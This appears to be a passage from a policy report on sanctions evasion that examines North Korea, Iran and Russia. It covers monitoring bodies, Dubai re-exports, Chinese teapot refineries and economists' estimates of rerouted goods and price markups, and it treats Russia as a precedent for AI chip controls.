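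Russia does not fit well into either of the usual types of sanctions buster. The Soviet Union subsidized Cuba for political reasons, whereas Russia needed shells for its war in Ukraine and bought them from one of the few governments willing to sell so many. Russia also had little to fear from secondary sanctions, because Western states had already cut it off from much of their trade and finance, and it was obtaining restricted goods through third countries. A target can evidently win a major state's protection by having something that state urgently wants, even if the two had little to do with each other a few years before.

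### Monitoring without the UN

Eleven governments formed the new team in October 2024: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. The team can publish without asking Russia or China, but it has no UN mandate, and no state has a duty to answer its letters. North Korea calls its activities "illegal", according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). The charge is weak, because no rule of international law stops a group of states from publishing what they know. But because the team consists of the United States and its partners, a government that distrusts them can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel with Chinese and Russian members.

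The team's second report, published in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who take computer jobs abroad, often under false identities. It found that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September, after stealing $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. About $1.4 billion of the 2025 total came from a single theft, from the exchange Bybit in February. The report also described North Korea using cryptocurrency to trade in raw materials and weapons. In January 2026 the US government said North Korea had stolen another $400 million in the last three months of 2025, bringing the year's total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

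Specialists have generally received this work well. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, rates the second report among the most comprehensive accounts of the country's cyber operations. Much of that report's material came from private companies that track stolen funds, which could provide it with or without a UN panel. The Panel's authority to question any government on the UN's behalf is harder to replace.

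The UN committee still exists but barely functions. In August 2026 it had no chair for the year because the Council's members had not agreed on how to share out such posts, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The country holding the Council's monthly presidency was expected to present the committee's regular report instead. In 2025 the members did not agree on the posts until May.

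### The case made by Moscow and Beijing

Russia had criticised the Panel well before the veto. In March 2024 its ambassador told the Council that the experts had come to rely on biased Western information, newspaper stories and poor-quality photographs. Russia offered to keep the Panel if the Council agreed to review the sanctions every year, with the aim of letting them lapse. The United States and its allies refused.

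Part of this argument deserves to be taken seriously. The Council promised in its resolutions to modify, suspend or lift the measures in light of North Korea's conduct. North Korea announced a moratorium on testing intercontinental missiles in 2018 and kept to it until 2022. China and Russia drafted resolutions in 2019 and 2021 that would have eased the sanctions, including the bans on exporting seafood and textiles and the order to send workers home, but the drafts never came to a vote. In Beijing's view, the United States used the sanctions to force North Korea to give up everything first, and a government that gets nothing for restraint has little reason to continue it. Opponents of relief answered that North Korea kept making nuclear material throughout the moratorium, and that easing the sanctions would have removed the main pressure on it to negotiate.

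China and Russia also point to the harm done to ordinary North Koreans. The Panel reported that aid organisations struggled to find banks willing to move their money, even though the resolutions exempt humanitarian work. China is also concerned, though it says so less openly, that a collapse in North Korea could send refugees across its border and bring American troops closer. It therefore prefers sanctions that hurt the North Korean government without endangering it.

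These are reasons for the Council to change the sanctions, but Russia is still bound by them because it voted for them and they remain in force. A complaint about the Panel's photographs also does not explain Russia's weapons imports during the Panel's investigation.

### Less trade, more missiles

The sanctions did cut North Korea's lawful trade. According to KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, the country's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to around $240 million in 2018, after the Council banned coal, seafood and textiles and while China was enforcing much of the ban. Smuggling made up part of the loss, though official statistics cannot show how much. But smugglers have to pay for false papers, idle ships and middlemen, so North Korea probably kept less from each tonne than before. The legal duty had most effect in this period, and that effect depended heavily on China's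 willingness to cooperate.

North Korea then turned to stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges, which customs officers could not prevent. Before laundering costs, the $2 billion or more that it stole in 2025 equals about 70 per cent of its 2016 exports. It did not need another government's help to break into an exchange, and bans on its coal and seafood exports did not get in the way. It did need people abroad to turn the proceeds into usable money, and states could have done more to find them.

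The sanctions failed in their main purpose, which was to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. It launched more than 120 ballistic missiles from 2006 to 2017, while the Council was building up the sanctions, and about 150 from 2019 to April 2025, when all of them were in force. The average rose from roughly ten a year to more than twenty. The sanctions may have made the programme slower and more expensive, though nobody can observe how it would have developed without them.

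UN sanctions did not keep foreign parts out of North Korea's missiles. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined remains of the missiles collected in Ukraine in 2024. One missile had components stamped "113", which probably stands for 2024 in North Korea's calendar, so Russia seems to have fired it within months of its manufacture. The researchers also found recently made foreign components. The manufacturers had not sold these to North Korea, which got them through distributors in other countries.

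## Iran: Dubai's traders and China's oil buyers

Most of the sanctions on Iran since 1979 have been American, so foreign firms that kept trading with Iran usually broke no law at home. Merchants in Dubai, the UAE's main port, sold Iran the American goods that American companies could not ship there directly. More recently, small private refineries in China have bought most of Iran's oil, usually at a discount. Both groups traded for money, but their governments allowed it for different reasons. Dubai's rulers depended on commerce, whereas China's government wants secure oil supplies and rejects American sanctions on principle.

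### Dubai's re-export trade

Before the 1979 revolution, the United States accounted for almost 20 per cent of Iran's trade. In April 1980, while Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage, the United States banned all trade with Iran. Iranian merchants turned to Dubai. Many had relatives and partners there, and it was only a day or two by boat from the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Early, whose thesis covers the trade from 1979 to 2005, reports that the UAE's imports from the United States rose from $100 million to $400 million in early 1980. Much of the increase went on to Iran. Small wooden cargo boats called dhows carried machinery, tyres, cigarettes and frozen pizzas across the Gulf.

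The UAE's federal government gave Iraq $1.5 billion in the first two years of the Iran–Iraq war, so it was not trying to rescue Iran. Dubai's traders lost most of their advantage when the United States lifted its trade ban in January 1981 and Iranians could buy directly again. In the second half of that year, Dubai's re-exports to Iran were 46 per cent below their 1980 level, though Iran's shortage of foreign currency explains part of the fall.

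When President Clinton banned nearly all American trade with Iran in 1995, Dubai's distributors already had customers there and boats to supply them. An executive at one distributor, Juma Majid, told The Washington Post that 60 to 70 per cent of the General Electric appliances it stocked had been going to Iran. He said he would obey a ban from his own president, but that the American government was not going to compensate him for lost sales. In 1997 Hewlett-Packard took on Redington Gulf, an Indian firm in Dubai, as a regional distributor. Redington built a sales network in Iran, and by 2007 Hewlett-Packard had 41 per cent of the Iranian printer market. Hewlett-Packard denied knowing that its products were being diverted to Iran, but one of its managers had said publicly in 1999 that its sales there were growing by 50 per cent a year.

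Dubai's free trade zone at Jebel Ali made trade with Iran easier to hide. The zone lies outside the UAE's customs territory, so firms can import goods, repackage them and re-export them without paying duty. A trader could repack an American product as a Chinese imitation, send it to Iran through ordinary channels, and have a partner there put it back in its original box. The zone had 298 firms in 1990 and about 2,200 in 2005, of which 409 were Iranian and 150 American. The UAE's re-exports to Iran rose from $1 billion in 1998 to $2.36 billion in 2002.

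The sanctions still made Iran pay more. A Dubai trader estimated in 1997 that middlemen added about 30 per cent to the price of an American computer, and that a server took a couple of months to arrive. One study that Early cites put the total cost of the American sanctions at $950 million to $1.5 billion a year from 1996 to 2001, around 1 per cent of Iran's economy.

### Why the United States let an ally carry on

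The UAE had good reason to fear Iran, which took full control of three disputed Gulf islands in 1992. Two years later the UAE signed a defence pact with the United States. But its constitution leaves each of the seven emirates wide control over its own commerce. The government in Abu Dhabi worried about the islands, while Dubai's ruling family owned businesses jointly with the merchants who traded with Iran.

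The United States knew about the trade but used little of its considerable leverage over the UAE, to which it had sold $8 billion worth of weapons between 1997 and 2000. From 1999 to early 2004, the Commerce Department rejected only 2 per cent of applications to export controlled goods to the UAE. Between 2000 and 2003, it carried out just 114 checks on whether such goods had stayed with the declared buyer.

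Early explains this partly by the UAE's military value. American forces used its air bases during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the US Navy made more than 500 ship visits to Dubai in 2005. An official at the American embassy said that trying to force export controls on the country "would be incredibly stupid". A second reason was that American companies that had lost sales looked for ways around the sanctions or lobbied for their removal, rather than asking their government to make foreigners join them. One lobbying group, USA\*Engage, represented more than 670 firms.

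Early also argues that the 1994 defence pact drew more sanctions-busting trade to Dubai, because American firms expected lenient treatment there. His figures support this less well than they support his account of American tolerance. Iran took about a quarter of Dubai's re-exports in 1990 and, according to a Dubai trade official, nearly a third in 1994, but between 18 and 25 per cent from 2001 to 2004. Trade with Iran grew greatly after the pact, but so did Dubai's trade with everyone else. The pact seems to have protected the traders from American pressure.

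### Pressure on Dubai's banks

American attention increased in 2004, when the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan came to light. Khan had visited Dubai 44 times since 1999. One of his companies, SMB Computers, operated from the Jebel Ali free zone and sent nuclear equipment to Libya and Iran. Most of the network's transactions broke no UAE law, because the country had almost no export controls.

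The UAE passed an export control law in 2007. By then the Security Council had begun to impose its own sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, which gave the UAE a legal duty to act. In 2010 the US Congress threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they served blacklisted Iranian banks. Even a trader in the free zone who needed nothing from the United States used a bank that needed dollars every day. Early concludes in his 2015 book that changes in American policy between 2006 and 2013 finally began to curb sanctions busting in the UAE and elsewhere.

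The trade continued despite the pressure. Some Iranian buyers had long used *hawala*, a system in which brokers in different countries pay out money on each other's behalf and settle later, with few written records. The couriers who flew gold to Dubai in 2012 also bypassed banks. These methods work better for small or occasional payments than for routinely financing a country's imports.

### Halkbank and the Turkish government

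The gold trade of 2012 led to the longest American prosecution of a foreign bank over Iran. Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, held money that Turkey owed Iran for oil and gas. American rules let Turkey keep buying if the money stayed in Turkey and Iran spent it on permitted goods, such as food. US prosecutors alleged that Halkbank secretly transferred $20 billion of these restricted funds. According to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*, they accused the bank of turning oil revenue into gold and cash, using front companies in Iran, Turkey and the UAE, and documenting food shipments that never took place.

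The gold trader Reza Zarrab pleaded guilty in 2017 and testified against a Halkbank executive, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, who served most of a 32-month sentence. Prosecutors also charged Turkey's former economy minister, who denied taking bribes from Zarrab. In 2019 they charged Halkbank, which pleaded not guilty and argued that, as a state-owned bank, it was immune from prosecution in another country. The American courts took until October 2025 to settle that the case could go ahead.

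Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdogan had called the prosecution of Halkbank "unlawful" and "ugly", and he raised it with President Donald Trump at the White House in September 2025. Turkish officials suggested a payment of about $100 million, two sources told Reuters. The agreement announced in March 2026 required no payment and no admission of guilt. Halkbank had to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran and let an outside firm review its controls, and a judge dismissed the case on 17 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026). Prosecutors explained the deal by pointing to Turkey's help in freeing Israeli hostages and arranging a ceasefire in Gaza, TRT World's *Türkiye's Halkbank and US agree on settlement, potentially ending years of litigation* reports.

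Halkbank said that it expected the settlement to improve its access to foreign funding and correspondent banks, which suggests that the charges had restricted both. But a country that imposes sanctions may give up a penalty to get another government's help elsewhere. Banks from allied countries don't always get such treatment. The French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for handling business with Iran, Sudan and Cuba, although France's president had protested.

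### Discounted oil for China's small refineries

China's independent refineries, known as "teapots", are mostly in the eastern province of Shandong. They account for roughly 90 per cent of Iran's oil sales, according to ABP Live's *Why Iran Is Offering China Discounted Oil*. China's large state oil companies have foreign investments and borrow in dollars, so they have mostly avoided Iranian oil since the United States restored its sanctions in 2018. A typical teapot pays for its crude in yuan, sells its fuel within China and owns little abroad. Losing access to American banks would harm it far less than it would harm a bank in Dubai.

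The oil reaches these refineries through a chain of traders and ageing tankers with obscure owners. Like the ships that supply North Korea, these tankers hide their positions and transfer cargo to other ships at sea, often near Malaysia. The receiving ship arrives in China with papers that name another country as the oil's origin, and Chinese customs statistics show almost no Iranian oil. Estimates of the trade therefore come from ship-tracking firms such as Kpler.

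Penalties on ships, ports and traders raise the cost of each delivery. The United States has also blacklisted refineries, including the Dalian plant of Hengli Petrochemical, one of China's largest independent refiners. Hengli has more foreign business to lose than a small independent refiner, but blacklisting it does not stop other refineries from buying Iranian oil.

China's government could stop the teapot refineries. Its quotas determine how much crude they may import, and it has kept issuing them. In spring 2026 it also urged the refineries not to cut production, to protect the country's fuel supply.

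The discount shows what the buyers gained. Before the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Iranian Light crude sold for about $10 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, according to Business Standard's *China's independent refiners buy Iran oil at premiums to Brent* (2026). Kpler estimated that Iran supplied up to about 13 per cent of China's seaborne crude imports, as Business Standard's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil* reports. China imports roughly ten million barrels a day by sea, so Iran's share was about 1.3 million. The yearly saving was then

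$10 × 1.3 million barrels × 365 days ≈ $4.7 billion.

This is probably an upper estimate. It uses Iran's highest share and assumes that the refineries would otherwise have paid the full Brent price, although they could also buy cheap Russian oil. If their next-best option had cost only $5 a barrel more than Iran's oil, the saving would have been about $2.4 billion. Iran was giving up around 15 per cent of its revenue at an oil price of $65 a barrel, and it also had to pay for the evasion.

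### What happened when the oil stopped being cheap

The war and several American policy changes moved the price sharply in 2026, and the buyers' response shows how loyal they were.

| Time in 2026 | Price of Iranian Light against Brent | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | about $10 below | American sanctions in force |
| April | $1.50 to $2 above | temporary American waiver for Iranian oil already at sea |
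| June, for July delivery | more than $1 below | weak fuel demand in China |
| July | $2 to $3 below | competing grades $5 to $8 below |

The last row comes from IranOilGas Network's *Iran's oil sales slow*. In July, Iranian oil was still cheaper than Brent but more expensive than its competitors. The teapots switched to crude from Iraq, Qatar and the UAE, and Iran, which had increased its exports during an interim peace deal with the United States, was left with unsold cargoes. American sanctions returned that month, according to AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026). Sales had already weakened by May, when Iran shipped 1.1 million barrels a day to China, the least since January 2025, and more than 50 million barrels were sitting on idle ships.

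The refineries evidently bought Iranian oil because it was cheap, whatever their government thought of American policy. A country imposing sanctions could therefore reduce the trade by making other oil cheaper, as well as by punishing the buyers.

In November 2026, Business Standard reported that an American naval blockade had all but cut off Iranian cargoes. China's teapot refineries were paying $11 to $13 a barrel more than Brent for Iraqi crude, and the Swiss trading company Mercuria had sold them up to 20 million barrels in the preceding weeks. The blockade nearly stopped a trade that years of penalties had only made more expensive. But a blockade is an act of force, and the United States was already at war with Iran when it imposed this one.

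### UN sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Security Council suspended its sanctions on Iran. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, contained a "snapback" procedure in case Iran broke its promises. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto continued relief but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

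Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. The Council did not agree to extend the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme*. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets. They do not ban purchases of Iranian oil, so the teapots would not break them by buying it.

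Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. They argue that the United States lost the right to use the procedure for restoring them when it left the deal in 2018, and that the three European countries lost it by later breaking their own commitments. They add that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The first argument has some force against the United States, which tried to use the procedure in 2020 and failed because nearly all the Council's members said it was no longer a party to the deal. It is weaker against the European countries, which had stayed in the deal, though they failed to deliver much of the trade Iran had expected. The expiry date matters only if the first argument is right, because the procedure had finished three weeks earlier.

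The dispute has left the UN with almost no working bodies to oversee the sanctions. The Council's Iran committee still had no chair more than nine months into 2026 and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). A panel of experts formally existed, but Russia and China rejected all eight candidates whom UN officials proposed in April. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, which ran out on 26 September, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports. Eleven members voted in favour. As with North Korea, a veto left the sanctions in force without UN monitors.

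Other governments can enforce the sanctions themselves, and the United States and its European allies treat them as binding on every UN member. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) notes that governments could set up a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea. Such a team could not replace the UN's nuclear inspectors, who have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

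### Whether outside trade made the sanctions fail

The best evidence that third parties mattered is that Iran's crude exports fell by more than half, and it accepted a nuclear deal, after most of them cooperated with sanctions. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey cut their purchases to earn exemptions from American penalties on their banks. Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, which cost it roughly $50 billion a year at the prices of the time. Iran accepted an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013 and the full deal in July 2015.

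Sanctions busting continued throughout. Iran had already earned the $20 billion that Halkbank allegedly moved over several years, and access to it must have helped. But the country was losing much more in oil sales. A coalition can evidently tolerate considerable leakage if the largest buyers take part.

Participation in the sanctions had widened, but other things had changed too. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek an agreement, as president. The United States became willing to let Iran keep a limited uranium enrichment programme, which it had long refused to do. Sanctions probably made a deal more attractive to Iran, but this deal also allowed it to keep enriching uranium.

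Two other episodes suggest that sanctions busters are not to blame for every failure. In 1981 Iran released the American hostages, although Dubai had been supplying it with American goods. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets, which Dubai's traders could not replace. In 2019 and 2020, after the United States had left the nuclear deal, Iran's oil exports at times fell below half a million barrels a day, less than in 2013. Iran still did not accept the much wider American demands, and it expanded its enrichment. China's later purchases help explain how Iran held out after that, but not why it refused when it was selling so little.

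Sanctions busting did more direct harm to the attempt to keep nuclear equipment out of Iran. Khan's network needed only a few companies in Dubai and a small number of shipments to give Iran technology that would have taken it years to develop alone. In Early's judgment, American efforts slowed the nuclear programme without stopping it. Most of Dubai's trade with Iran was in consumer goods, so halving it would have hurt many merchants without necessarily stopping any centrifuge parts.

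## Russia: restricted goods rerouted through third countries

The sanctions on Russia are the closest precedent for controls on AI chips, because so many of the restricted goods are electronic. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and most other rich economies stopped selling Russia microchips, machine tools and thousands of other products. Russia can veto UN sanctions against itself, as it vetoed the monitoring of UN sanctions on North Korea, so China, Turkey, the UAE and the countries of Central Asia and the Caucasus had no legal duty to join in. Within months, restricted goods were reaching Russia through all of them, at a higher price. The price increase is a cost to Russia and a potential profit for third parties that undermine the sanctions.

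### Goods found in Russian weapons

The governments sanctioning Russia keep a joint list of the products that matter most to its arms industry, the Common High Priority List. It covers 50 types of product, from microelectronics for missiles to high-precision machine tools (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia’s Access to War-Critical Technology*). The list draws on what investigators find in captured and destroyed Russian weapons. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics examined almost 2,800 foreign components from these weapons (KSE Institute, *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*). About 72 per cent of the parts came from the United States (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

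The KSE Institute estimated that Russia imported more than $22 billion of components critical to its military industry in the first ten months of 2023. Gerut cites a US Senate report's figure of $8.8 billion for the same months, which probably covers a narrower list of components.

Most of the chips in Russian missiles are cheap and ordinary. Companies sell nearly a trillion chips a year, and advanced AI processors are a small percentage of them. The rest go into cars, medical devices and household electronics, so a trader in almost any country can buy the kind used in missiles without attracting attention. AI chips should be easier to control because so few firms make them, but each one sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a smuggler can make far more profit on it than on a microcontroller.

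### How economists detect rerouting

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after the invasion. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) therefore uses "mirror statistics", the export records of Russia's trading partners. Other researchers have obtained Russian customs records, which list individual shipments.

In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) used mirror statistics to track monthly EU and British exports from January 2017 to December 2023. They focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with very few checks. After the sanctions began, EU and British exports to Russia more than halved, while exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan grew to several times their earlier average.

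The boom in exports to Kyrgyzstan could have causes other than rerouting to Russia, so the three economists made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, restricted and unrestricted goods, and Russia's neighbours and the rest of the world. Suppose EU exports of restricted goods to Kyrgyzstan grow by 80 per cent and those of unrestricted goods by 50 per cent. General growth in Kyrgyz demand could account for 50 percentage points of the increase, which leaves 30. If exports of restricted goods to the rest of the world also grew 5 points faster than those of unrestricted goods, 25 points would still need an explanation specific to Russia's neighbours.

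They found that exports of restricted goods to the three countries rose 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. Those countries' exports of restricted goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their other exports there. Restricted and unrestricted goods had followed similar trends before March 2022, and the new routes appeared two to four months after the sanctions.

Kazakhstan often had no record of importing the restricted goods that the EU reported exporting there. This is evidence against an innocent explanation for the rise in exports, in which Kazakh buyers only changed suppliers. A Kazakh factory that used to buy German machines from a distributor in Moscow, for example, might now order them directly from Germany. EU exports to Kazakhstan would then rise even though nothing extra went to Russia, but Kazakhstan would record the machines as imports when they arrived.

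Many goods travel from Europe to Central Asia by road through Russia. Chupilkin and his co-authors compared the exports that EU countries reported to each of the three countries with the imports those countries recorded. The two figures roughly matched until 2021. In both 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods left the EU and Britain for these countries but did not appear in their import records. In one category of engine parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded about 95 per cent of what the EU and Britain reported sending them in 2021, and 17 per cent in 2022. The gap did not widen for India, which trades with both the EU and Russia but has no land border with the customs union. It widened only slightly for neighbours outside the union, probably because border officials there record whether goods leave Russia.

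The researchers estimate that 50 to 60 per cent of the trade that probably went through intermediaries in the three countries disappeared in this way. Trucks unloaded in Russia, which was cheaper than driving to Kyrgyzstan and back.

Cruder comparisons can greatly exaggerate rerouting. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that imports by Turkey, the UAE and countries in the Balkans, the Caucasus and Central Asia rose by $133 billion in 2022 and 2023, more than the $114 billion fall in Russia's imports from the EU and the United States. It adds that several of these economies were growing quickly. The EU, Britain and the United States exported only about $5 billion in extra restricted goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

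The UAE and Hong Kong are harder to assess. Bruegel's *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* lists both, along with mainland China and Turkey, among the main routes for battlefield goods. But the KSE Institute's *CHP Q2 2026 Report*, a regular survey of Russia's imports of high-priority goods, has no data from the UAE and only partial data from Hong Kong and Kazakhstan. The institute believes it still covers 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports. Researchers may know so much about Central Asia partly because its trade shows up in European records.

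### How much of the lost trade came back

On average, rerouting through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan replaced less than 10 per cent of the restricted goods that the EU and Britain had stopped selling to Russia, but the share varied widely between products. For more than 450 product categories, the extra exports to the three countries equalled over half of the lost sales to Russia, and for laptops they exceeded the entire loss.

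A second study, *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), used Russian customs records of individual shipments from outside the customs union. The records include brand names, so the study could identify Western-brand goods that never entered a country that had imposed sanctions, such as a phone designed in California, made in China and sold to Russia by a trader in Hong Kong. The study divided Russia's imports into Western brands sold by Western traders, Western brands sold by traders in neutral countries, and brands from neutral countries.

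Direct sales of Western brands fell by around 70 per cent. For industrial and military-related goods, traders in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost sales. Russian buyers replaced a further 23 to 40 per cent by switching to other brands. By mid-2023 neutral traders handled nearly 40 per cent of Russia's imports of Western brands, a business that had hardly existed before the war. Some Western companies had withdrawn from Russia completely, going further than the law required. Sales of their products fell more than those of companies that stayed, but neutral traders also handled a larger share of the remaining sales and charged more for the products.

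Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found that rerouting played a larger role. They matched about 6,000 product codes with the sanctions of 35 countries, and compared Russia's imports of each product before and after the war began. Imports from sanctioning countries fell by 55 per cent for products those countries had banned, relative to products they had not. Imports of the banned products from countries friendly to Russia rose by almost 150 per cent. Nearly all of this increase was rerouted, according to Russian customs forms, which list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. Roughly two-thirds of the increase came originally from the sanctioning countries.

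The two studies differ on whether Russia mainly rerouted Western goods or bought substitutes, which may be partly due to their methods. Egorov and colleagues measured how much more Russia's imports of restricted goods grew than its imports of other goods from the same country. If China sold Russia more of everything, they would not count that general growth as substitution, whereas the study of brands would count any switch to a Chinese brand.

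More recent figures from Ukraine suggest that Russia is replacing Western goods with goods made elsewhere. *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026), a KSE Institute presentation, puts China's share of Russia's imports of high-priority goods at about 75 per cent. Producers outside the sanctioning countries made about 67 per cent of the total, up from 55 per cent in 2023. Western manufacturers and their foreign factories would therefore account for at most a third. But the presentation notes that public trade data cannot distinguish goods made by Chinese companies from Western goods that pass through China, so these shares are uncertain.

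The studies agree that Russia did not fully replace the imports it lost overall. Egorov and colleagues estimate that its total imports of restricted products were 27 per cent lower through 2023, even after rerouting and substitution, so third parties had replaced about half of what the sanctions removed. Russian firms that had relied on those imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent. The lost revenue suggests that the missing goods did not simply enter Russia unrecorded.

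Russia found replacement suppliers more often for the restricted goods it wanted most. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023. They found that other suppliers had fully replaced the lost Western deliveries for 37 per cent of all restricted products, but for 73 per cent of those on the high-priority list. The list covers the goods that sanctioning countries most wanted to keep out of Russia, and the wartime value of these goods to Russia gave traders the strongest reason to supply them.

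### What Russia pays

These studies usually measure price by unit value, the value of a shipment divided by its quantity. Unit value rises if a seller charges more for the same part, but also if a buyer switches to a better one. The studies therefore compare similar purchases as far as possible, for example by using what other countries paid for the same product from the same supplier.

| Goods | Price increase | Where measured | Source |
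|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority goods from countries without sanctions | 122% | Russian border | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Restricted goods from Central Asia | about 100% | Russian border | Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* |
| Exports to Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | about 70% | exporting country | *Lost in transit* |
| Restricted goods from China | 40–60% more than other products | Russian border | Simola |
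| Western-brand goods under sanctions | about 25% more than neutral brands | Russian border | *Decision to leave* |
| Military-related and industrial goods from China | 10–15% more than unrestricted goods | exporting country | *Lost in transit* |

Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, summarises work by the Bank and others. The figures differ partly because the studies compare different things. Based on these figures, much of the increase appears to arise between the exporting country and the Russian border.

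Under Emlinger and Lefebvre's estimates, a Chinese or Turkish exporter now charges about $145 for a high-priority part that it sold to Russia for $100 before the war. Costs between the exporter's declaration and the Russian border add 53 per cent, so the Russian importer pays about $222. The $77 difference goes to whoever ships, insures and handles the part on the way, and may include the margins of middlemen who reinvoice it.

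The paper concludes that higher profit margins are the main reason for the rise in Russia's import prices. That holds for its imports as a whole, for which transport and insurance added only 3 per cent. For high-priority goods, costs along the way contributed slightly more to the rise than exporters' prices did. Some of those costs cover real risks and detours, so they are not all profit.

Russian buyers probably also get lower quality. Before the war, imports from the sanctioning countries cost on average 78 per cent more than the same category of goods from elsewhere, presumably because they were better. If that average applied here, a Russian buyer who once paid $178 for a Western part would now pay $222, or 25 per cent more, for a substitute that used to cost $100. Simola cites Russian surveys in which firms often reported that substitutes, particularly from China, were of lower quality.

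The total is bearable for a government at war. If Russia bought high-priority goods at the rate in Gerut's figures, it spent about $10.6 billion a year on them. Had all of them carried the full increase, the extra cost would have been

$10.6 billion × 122 ÷ 222 ≈ $5.8 billion.

This is an upper estimate, because prices of the goods that still came directly from sanctioning countries rose much less. The estimate equals about 5 per cent of Russia's military spending in 2023, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at roughly $109 billion. A buyer who needs a missile part will pay double for it, and higher prices attract more traders. An AI developer with plenty of money and no other source of chips might also pay a large markup.

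Third parties have also profited from Russia's exports. Between 2023 and 2025, Russian oil sold for an average of $14 a barrel less than North Sea oil, according to Simola. China and India buy nearly 60 per cent of Russia's crude oil and refined products, or around 4.5 million barrels a day, so the discount was worth at most about $23 billion a year to them, before the added cost of longer voyages. Unlike most of the trade in battlefield goods, this oil trade was partly what the sanctioning states intended. They let their own shipping and insurance companies handle Russian oil sold below a set price because they wanted Russia to earn less without causing a world shortage.

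### The threat to foreign banks

Banks had already shown some ability to restrain this trade. Many exporters ask for a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the goods have shipped, and the banks on both sides must check who their customers are. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that exports of restricted goods to Russia's three neighbours increased much less for products that usually need such letters.

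On 22 December 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's arms industry. As in Dubai a decade earlier, the threat relied on the banks' need for dollars. In June 2024 the Treasury extended the threat to dealings with almost any Russian party on its main blacklist, which included Russia's largest banks.

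Banks in China, Turkey and the UAE began to delay or refuse payments from Russia. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* reported in August 2024 that Russian imports had fallen after a surge at the end of 2023. It attributed the fall to payment difficulties, which the American orders had made worse. Weak demand was an unlikely cause, since the Russian economy was growing strongly and the rouble's purchasing power abroad had risen. According to Chinese customs data, China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier.

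The fall did not last long. China's exports to Russia were about 4 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2023. Russian importers had found small regional banks with little American business to lose, and agents who would arrange payments for a commission. The export figures cover all goods, so trade in high-priority products may have fallen further or for longer. The studies of rerouting cannot show whether it did, because the data in three of the four main ones end in December 2023, just as the order took effect.

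The United States made its threat more credible in January 2025, when it blacklisted Keremet Bank, a Kyrgyz lender that it accused of helping a Russian bank evade sanctions. It did not cut off any large Chinese bank in 2024, because doing so would have risked serious damage to US trade and finance. The threat therefore worked best on banks that depended heavily on the dollar. Smaller banks could still handle trade with Russia, much as China's teapot refineries could still buy Iranian oil despite US penalties.

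### Pressure on the transit countries

The EU first acted against goods disappearing in transit through Russia in February 2023, when it restricted the transit of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In June it extended the restriction to many industrial goods. The share of dual-use goods that disappeared then fell relative to other goods, though the diversion continued. Chupilkin and his co-authors suggest that the threat of penalties on intermediaries also contributed to the fall. A wider ban would have hurt genuine importers in landlocked countries, which have few other land routes to Europe.

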